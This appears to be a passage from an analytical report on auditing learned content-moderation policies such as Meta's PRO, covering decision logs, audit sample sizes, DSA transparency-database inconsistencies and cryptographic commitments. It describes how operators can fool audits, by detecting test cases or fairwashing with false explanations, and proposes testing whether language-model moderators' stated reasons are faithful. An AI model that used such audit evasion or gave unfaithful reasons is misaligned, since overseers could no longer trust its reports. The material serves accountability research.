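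The usual reply is that accuracy would suffer, leading to missed abuse and wrongful sanctions. This reply is strong when the system is reading posts. Keydar and colleagues describe how word-list filters remove slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and miss deliberately misspelled insults. No short list of conditions captures sarcasm. The reply is weaker when the system is choosing sanctions, because the inputs are mostly facts about an account, the kind of data Rudin has in mind.

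Meta's system partly supports her view. PRO's linear models are simple enough for engineers to interpret, and they clearly outperformed the hand-written rules on Instagram. Separating the rewards needn't make learning worse either. *Integrating Policy Summaries* reports comparable learning with and without separated rewards in a simulated driving task. PRO's prediction errors were also comparable on the two networks, with 201 features on Instagram and only 15 on Facebook. The networks have different users, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the complexity may be unnecessary.

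PRO is linear but still not easy to read. With one coefficient per feature, the 27 Instagram models would have 5,427 coefficients in total, and the 18 Facebook models would have 270. A person could study the smaller set in an afternoon, but the system refits it the next day. Coefficients can also mislead when features overlap. If the number of requests and the number of sessions rise together, the fitting procedure may split their influence so that neither coefficient means much.

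A larger problem is that some of the features are scores from other classifiers. For a power user, the decomposition might show that PRO predicted a lot of scraping, and the coefficients might show that this came mainly from a high automation score. She still wouldn't learn why that score was high, which is what she most needs to know. Only PRO's last stage is readable, and Rudin's argument would require Meta to open or replace the classifiers as well.

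### What would settle the question

Wilson and colleagues compared PRO with hand-written rules but not with a more complex learned policy, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much accuracy PRO loses by using readable models. Meta could find out by randomly assigning flagged accounts to three versions with the same budgets: a linear one with 15 features, a linear one with 201, and a neural network. It should count wrongful sanctions separately for heavy users.

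Such a trial would have to be large. The Facebook experiment had about 495,000 accounts in each group and only just detected a 4.5 per cent difference in scraping. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent difference would require roughly nine times as many, or about 4.7 million accounts in each group. A company that trains each model on 8 million accounts could run a trial of that size. If the smallest version came within 2 per cent of the neural network, accuracy would be a weak reason to use a policy nobody can read. If the gap were 20 per cent, accuracy would be a serious reason to use the network, and members could decide how much more abuse they would accept in return for clearer reasons.

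Language models that moderate posts need a test of whether the reasons they give are the ones behind their verdicts. Researchers could write 1,000 pairs of posts that differ in one detail, such as the source of a quotation, and submit each post several times to allow for random variation. Wherever the verdict reliably changes, they would check whether the explanation mentions the detail. Running the test before and after reward training would show whether the training makes the reasons less truthful as the verdicts improve. An operator could publish the percentage of explanations that mention the detail, so that users would know how far to believe a machine-written reason.

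## Can logs and audits be trusted when the system keeps changing?

If an operator published how often its own explanations named the real cause of a decision, outsiders could check that figure only against records of the decisions. Those records are unreliable if the operator can secretly rewrite them. A learned enforcement policy is also hard to audit because it changes over time, so the version that disabled someone's account in April may no longer exist when an auditor arrives in December.

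### What a decision log has to hold

The invented entry below shows what an examiner would need to reproduce one sanction. It continues the example of the account that the system disabled on 13 April, the day before *w* rose from 15 to 18.

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 April, 09:42:17 | Nobody can tell which version applied |
| Inputs used | All 201 features as they stood then, including 4,000 requests in an hour | A rerun uses today's values |
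| Model version | An identifier for the 27 models trained overnight | A rerun uses the wrong predictions |
| Weights in force | *w* = 15 | The same predictions can lead to a different sanction |
| Action probabilities | Disable 70%, CAPTCHA 25%, no action 5%, with the random values drawn | Nobody can separate chance from policy |
| Action taken | Account disabled | There is nothing to compare a rerun with |
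| Human involvement | None before the sanction | The operator can later claim that a person decided |
| Appeal result | Reversed by a reviewer on 21 April | A false alarm counts as a success |

The operator must also keep the models themselves, since a model's identifier is useless once the file is lost. It should record each appeal result as a new entry that points to the old one, because staff who can edit old entries can also falsify them.

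Storing the features used in each decision takes little space. If each of 201 features takes four bytes, a million decisions a day need about 0.8 gigabytes, or about 290 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop.

### What the probabilities are for

The probabilities let an auditor estimate what a different policy would have done, without trying that policy on anyone.

Suppose the current policy either logs flagged users out of all their sessions or shows them a CAPTCHA. It logs out 90 per cent of occasional users and 10 per cent of heavy users. An occasional user who is logged out loses one hour, and a heavy user loses five. If there are 1,000 flagged users of each kind, the policy logs out 900 occasional users and 100 heavy ones, who lose 1.4 hours on average. Logging everyone out would raise the average loss to three hours, but an operator considering that change might still quote 1.4,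 because heavy users are underrepresented among the people logged out so far.

The log can correct this. For each past decision, let *p* be the probability that the old policy gave to the action it took, and *q* the probability that the new policy would give to the same action. The estimate is

expected harm = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum of (*q* ÷ *p*) × observed harm,

where *n* is the number of decisions. The new policy always logs people out, so *q* is 1 for those cases and 0 for the CAPTCHAs. Each occasional user who was logged out counts 1 ÷ 0.9 times, and each heavy user counts 10 times. The result is (1,000 + 5,000) ÷ 2,000, or three hours. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting.

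Weighting logged outcomes fails where the old policy never tried an action, because the log then contains no outcomes to weight. It is also unreliable where the policy tried an action very rarely. At a probability of 1 per cent, each case counts a hundred times, so a few odd outcomes can swing the estimate. Besides helping the system learn, exploration therefore produces the evidence that outsiders need to judge the alternatives.

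PRO would need an extra step to estimate the probability of the action it picks, because Thompson sampling doesn't calculate it. The operator could repeat the draw a thousand times for each account and count how often each action was picked. The operator would have to do this when the decision is made, or keep everything needed to do it later.

### Records that the operator also has to delete

Logs that can be used to reconstruct moderation decisions also contain detailed personal data, mostly about people who did nothing wrong. European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases erase it on request. Meta's team deleted identifying data within 90 days, although European users have at least six months to complain about a sanction.

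An operator can reduce the conflict by separating information about the system from information about individual people. Models, weights, budgets and totals describe the system, so the operator can usually keep them for years. It can encrypt each person's inputs with a separate key and destroy that key when the period for complaints ends or, if the person appeals, when the case is over. After that, the log still shows that a decision took place and under which version, but nobody can reconstruct the decision.

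Auditors therefore have to draw their sample and examine it while the keys exist, which favours several small audits a year over one large one. A privacy regulator might still object to keeping every innocent user's inputs for six months in case that user complains. The operator could instead keep full inputs only for everyone it sanctioned and for a random sample of the people it flagged but left alone.

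### Hundreds of versions a year

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether wrongful sanctions have risen from 5 per cent of all sanctions to 7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the auditor must review

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

decisions from each of the two versions. That is manageable for a system that changes twice a year. A system that retrains every night has 365 versions, and 2,200 decisions from each would make about 800,000 reviews. At 20 minutes a review, this would occupy roughly 150 people for a year.

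Pooling the whole year doesn't help. If the rate rose to 7 per cent for 30 days and then went back, the yearly average would be 5.16 per cent, and distinguishing that from 5 per cent would take about 280,000 reviews in each group being compared. Testing every version separately would produce too many false alarms, about 18 from 365 tests at the 5 per cent significance level even if nothing ever changed. Using a stricter level to prevent this would increase the sample needed for each version to about 6,100 reviews.

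A better method is to have experts decide once which of, say, 10,000 flagged accounts belong to legitimate users. The auditor could then run every stored version of the system on those accounts and count how many legitimate ones each would disable. This requires the old models and inputs. The auditor would also need to replace some of the accounts every month, because the set slowly becomes unrepresentative as users and abusers change their habits.

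The auditor can also review more decisions around the times when the system's behavior changed. If a change record, such as a Reward Report, shows 12 days in the year on which the mix of sanctions shifted sharply, reviewing 2,200 decisions from before each shift and 2,200 from after it takes about 53,000 reviews. However, this relies on a record that the operator wrote.

### What platforms' own records have shown

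The European Union's public database of statements of reasons is the largest test so far of whether platforms describe their own enforcement accurately. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million records that 16 large services submitted over ten days in November 2023. Only eight of the 33 fields about content were always mandatory. One of these is for the facts and circumstances behind the decision and holds up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half the records, used the same text in this field 99.5 per cent of the time. TikTok used one short sentence in 98.5 per cent of its records, saying that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used two texts between them, one for content and one for accounts.

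Such records comply with the form, but a reader can learn almost nothing about the case from them. An auditor of a learned policy would learn even less, because the database has fields for whether software detected the problem and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, but none for the policy's version, its weights or the probability of the sanction.

The entries are also unreliable. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared all 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. TikTok's report put the share of content it removed automatically at 45 per cent, but in the database it was 95 per cent. X reported automating 74 per cent of its actions on accounts, but marked all its database records as involving no automation. X also recorded acting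 on every post the day it was created, which Trujillo and colleagues found very implausible for a process without automation.

The European Commission responded by standardising the reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first standardised reports, for the second half of 2025, against 630 million database records. They still found substantial inconsistencies for all eight platforms. The figures below count actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and the two columns should roughly match.

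| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Pinterest's report and database entries gave similar totals, but they differed more than any other platform's on how much of the moderation was automated. Meta's reports described extensive automation, but none of its database records listed a fully automated decision.

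Some accuracy figures are hard to believe as well. Recall is the share of violating content that a system catches. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements. If the first figure is taken literally, its software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violating posts. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two numbers differently, but a reader can't tell from the report.

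Platforms also differed in how quickly they submitted records, which matters when a system changes daily. LinkedIn generally submitted them on the day of the decision. X submitted nothing on 52 days. Its median delay was about 31 days, during which a policy like PRO would have retrained about 31 times.

None of this proves that a platform lied. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the mismatches could come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law. The researchers can't tell which record is more accurate, or detect actions that a platform left out of both records. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission discussed data quality and these inconsistencies with platforms on 2 December, and that participants promised to cooperate.

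The studies found these problems only because the law made platforms describe the same activity twice. Someone who read only X's report, one of the most detailed, would have had little reason to doubt it. A community that wants reliable records should therefore ask the operator for at least two separately produced records of the same activity and have someone compare them.

### What auditors examined in 2026

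Independent auditors could make that comparison with internal data, but their latest reports have large gaps. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the documents companies had published by 1 December. Many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because regulators had more detailed information that the auditors couldn't see. KPMG gave no view on TikTok's transparency obligations or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven risks at the online shop Shein.

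Auditors often skipped the areas that worried regulators most. This is understandable, because an auditor who lacks the evidence shouldn't give an opinion. But the public can't see the regulators' files either, so it has no assessment until the case ends.

Scott and Jahangir don't include automated moderation among their five themes. The nearest figure they give is from TikTok, which said it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 per cent of them automatically. They note that it was unclear whether this covered all such videos on the platform, and no one can judge how well the software works without knowing that. Several companies, including Meta and TikTok, also changed how they score risks, so readers can't easily compare 2026 with earlier years.

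Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company hadn't shown that its safeguards against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. FTI also rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. These disagreements concern policies and results that outsiders can observe, but only someone with access to the system can see a change in *w*.

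### Answering the auditor differently

Access helps only if the auditor sees the same system that users do. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an operator could similarly detect test accounts and moderate them differently.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formally describes how a platform can manipulate an audit. The auditor sends a set of test cases, and the platform computes its real model's answers. If these look unfair, the platform changes enough of them to pass before returning the set. The paper assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform recognises every test case and sees them all before answering. The auditor can't detect the change from the answers alone, and so needs prior knowledge of what honest answers would look like.

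In moderation, this knowledge could come from users. If an operator tells an auditor that it disables 5 per cent of legitimate accounts in some group, but a users' association has collected notices suggesting 20 per cent, the auditor has reason to investigate.

Another defence is to hide from the provider which answers the auditor examines. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without letting its owner learn which ones. The provider has to answer a large set of cases, and the auditor examines only a few of the answers.

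An operator that falsifies answers is more likely to be caught if it doesn't know which cases the auditor will use. Suppose it wants to make a wrongful-sanction rate of 7 per cent look like 5 per cent, so it must falsify 2 per cent of the answers. If it knows which 1,000 cases the auditor will use, it must falsify 20 answers. If the auditor might use any of 100,000, it must falsify 2,000. Suppose also that each false answer has a 1 per cent chance of contradicting evidence that turns up later, such as a notice that a user kept. The chance that at least one is exposed is then about 18 per cent with 20 false answers and almost 100 per cent with 2,000.

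The provider could still run a more lenient model for the whole audit. Catching that requires some evidence from the live service, so Godinot and colleagues claim that their method makes cheating harder to do and easier to detect, not that it makes cheating impossible.

Researchers are also trying to detect individual false answers automatically. In one case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's response to another input, chosen to flip the result and be hard to notice. The researchers train a detector on about 1,050 models and test it on models it hasn't seen. The models are small classifiers with five input features, so a detector that worked on them might not work on a system with 201 features.

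### Giving false reasons

An operator can also decide by its own criteria and lie about why. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a bouncer who turns a customer away from a club because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The customer knows that he is wearing white shoes and was turned away, but he can't check whether the club turns away everyone in white shoes.

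They prove that the same is true of any single explanation from a remote service. The operator makes its decision using a factor it wants to hide. It then invents a second model that ignores this factor but gives the same decision for this one person, and explains that model instead. Such a model always exists and is easy to find. When there are two possible decisions, half of all models that ignore the factor give the same decision as the operator's.

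People can expose lies of this kind by comparing cases. If two people differ only in the hidden factor and get different decisions, the stated reason can't be the whole truth. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such pairs occur, using 30 neural networks trained on German credit records. Swapping one person's age, sex and status, employment and foreigner status for another's changed the decision 4.25 per cent of the time, compared with 0.27 per cent for sex and status alone. They calculate that a user would need to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs, depending on the factor, to be 99 per cent confident that no such influence existed. (If every test were independent and had the average chance of success, about 106 to 1,700 would be enough.) An operator could block anyone who sent that many test queries.

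The test doesn't transfer directly to a policy that explores, because a mismatched pair then proves nothing unless the log also contains the probabilities and random values. The test also can't reveal an objective weight, such as the one Meta put on the cost of text messages, because swapping one account's features for another's doesn't change the weights.

A summary of a whole policy can also be false. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They measured unfairness as the gap between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners, which was 0.13 among the people demanding an explanation. Their program searched for short lists of rules that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list matched 90.8 per cent of the model's decisions with a gap of 0.058. A standard tool for finding influential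 features ranked gender second in the real model and last in the imitation.

Individual complainants fared worse. The model had rejected 2,634 women for whom its decisions about similar people showed some unfairness. For every one of them, the program could find a rule list that agreed with her rejection and had no gender gap among those similar people. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later showed that misleading explanations can also justify decisions about new people, and can carry over from one model to another. It concludes that detecting such explanations will be difficult in practice.

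In the census example, the unfairness was in the 9 per cent of decisions where the rule list and the real model disagreed, so an auditor should ask to see those cases.

### Logs that show tampering

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest looking to cryptography. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

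In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The operator could recalculate every later entry to hide this, so the chain is useful only if outsiders regularly receive the latest hash and keep it. Checking an old entry against that hash requires recomputing the hash of every entry in between, which is slow when there are millions.

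A Merkle tree is faster. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains, which it publishes. Suppose there are eight entries and a user wants to check that the log contains hers as the third. She hashes her entry and needs only three more hashes from the operator, those for entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. Hashing them together in order should give the published root. This check is called an inclusion proof, and for a million entries it needs 20 hashes from the operator, or 640 bytes.

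A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier one. If yesterday's log had four entries and today's has eight, yesterday's root is the hash of entries 1–4. The operator supplies the hash of entries 5–8, and anyone can check that combining the two hashes gives today's root. If the operator had deleted or changed an old entry, it couldn't produce a valid proof. Web browsers already rely on these logs to expose wrongly issued security certificates, so the method works at a large scale.

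Hashed personal data can still be exposed, because someone could guess a person's inputs, hash the guess and compare it with the log. To prevent this, the operator mixes a secret random number into each hash and deletes the number along with the inputs when the retention period ends.

A Merkle tree can't show that the operator logged every decision. To help expose omissions, the operator could send each sanctioned user a signed receipt to check against the log. If one user in a thousand checked, someone would almost certainly notice 10,000 missing sanctions, but the chance of anyone noticing 50, perhaps against the same few power users, would be about 5 per cent. Outsiders must also compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people.

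Trujillo and colleagues propose a simpler process for the European reports, with each file hashed on submission and its format checked automatically. This would prevent silent corrections later and catch many formatting mistakes, but it wouldn't have made YouTube's two totals agree.

### Committing to a policy before using it

A log can accurately record a decision that broke the operator's own policy. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations commit to a policy before applying it, so that they can later prove they applied it to everyone.

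Each night, an operator like Meta would hash its new models and weights together with a secret random number and publish the result, called a commitment. Nobody could work out the models or weights from the commitment, and the operator couldn't later produce different ones that match it. During an audit, the operator would hand over the models, the weights and the secret number, and the auditor would check them against the commitment and rerun a sample of decisions. A year of nightly commitments takes up less than 12 kilobytes, so frequent retraining is no obstacle.

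Random choices need a commitment as well. Without one, an operator could keep drawing until it got the sanction it wanted and log only the last draw. Kroll and colleagues discuss lotteries, where the same problem arises. To prevent this, the operator can commit to a secret starting number in advance and combine it with a public one that it can't predict or control, such as the result of a public random draw. The combination then determines every later random choice.

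If the operator publishes exactly one commitment a night and every log entry refers to it, an auditor can confirm that the policy was in place before the decision and wasn't changed to suit the case. These checks don't show whether the policy was good, because a commitment to set *w* at zero, which ignores all harm to users, would pass them all.

### Proving a decision without revealing the model

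Somebody has to see the models to use a commitment, and an operator may refuse to show them for fear of helping people evade moderation or exposing trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Here, the operator would prove that "the models and weights we committed to last night, given these inputs and this random number, produce this sanction."

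The operator rewrites the policy's calculation as a long list of simple equations and runs the calculation. A program then uses the results to produce a short proof that all the equations hold. The user or auditor checks the proof against the published commitment without learning any coefficients. An operator that had used another model couldn't produce a valid proof.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than making the decision. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per proof, a platform making a million decisions a day would need over 10,000 machines running around the clock. PRO's last stage has only some 5,400 coefficients, about two million times fewer, and should take far less computing to prove. But a proof of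 that stage alone would not cover the classifiers that supply its scores, which include the largest models.

After the operator had logged its decisions, an auditor could pick some at random and ask for proofs of only those. If the operator had departed from its committed policy in 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 500 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes each, 500 proofs would take 125 machine-hours, which any large platform can manage.

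| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since outsiders received the root | Whether the entry was true, and whether others are missing |
| Receipts for users | The log includes the sanctions of people who check | Omissions that affect few people, or people who don't check |
| Commitment | The policy existed before the decision | Whether the operator used it, until someone reruns the case |
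| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed policy produced this sanction from these inputs | Whether the inputs were true and the policy fair |

The last gap matters most to someone whose account has been wrongly disabled. If a fault in the counting software turned 400 requests into 4,000, the operator could log the false number, preserve it perfectly and prove that the right model had acted on it. Only evidence from outside the system, such as the user's description of what she did, can correct the error, so technical proofs can't replace appeals.

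An operator could prove some claims about fairness without revealing its models. For example, it could prove that, in an agreed set of accounts, the policy it committed to disables the accounts of legitimate heavy users no more than twice as often as those of legitimate occasional users. People would still have to decide who counts as legitimate and whether a ratio of two is acceptable.

### What would settle the dispute

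Sceptics think auditors can never keep up with a system that changes every night, while supporters of these methods think good records can make up for the speed. Researchers could test this by hiding faults in copies of a moderation system and seeing who finds them. In some copies, wrongful sanctions would rise from 5 to 7 per cent for a month. In others, the total would stay the same but more of the wrongful sanctions would fall on heavy users. In others still, the operator would delete log entries, use a gentler policy for test cases, or feed the system false inputs. An equal number of copies would have no fault, to show how often auditors accuse honest operators.

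The researchers would randomly assign audit teams to four kinds of access. The first group would get only the operator's reports, and the second could also send test queries. The third would have full decision logs with probabilities and stored models, and the fourth would have the same logs backed by receipts and commitments. The researchers would need about 90 faulty copies for each kind of access to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

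If teams with full logs found most of the faults and teams with reports found few, daily retraining would not be a good reason to skip audits. The fourth group's results would show whether cryptography is worth using, which depends on how many dishonest operators get past auditors who have ordinary logs. No group is likely to catch false inputs often unless the test also gives them complaints from simulated users.

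A platform could start sooner with a smaller, six-month test. It could send every sanctioned user a receipt and let an outside group compare the receipts users volunteered with the platform's log, public database entries and yearly report. X's 2025 records would have failed this check within days.
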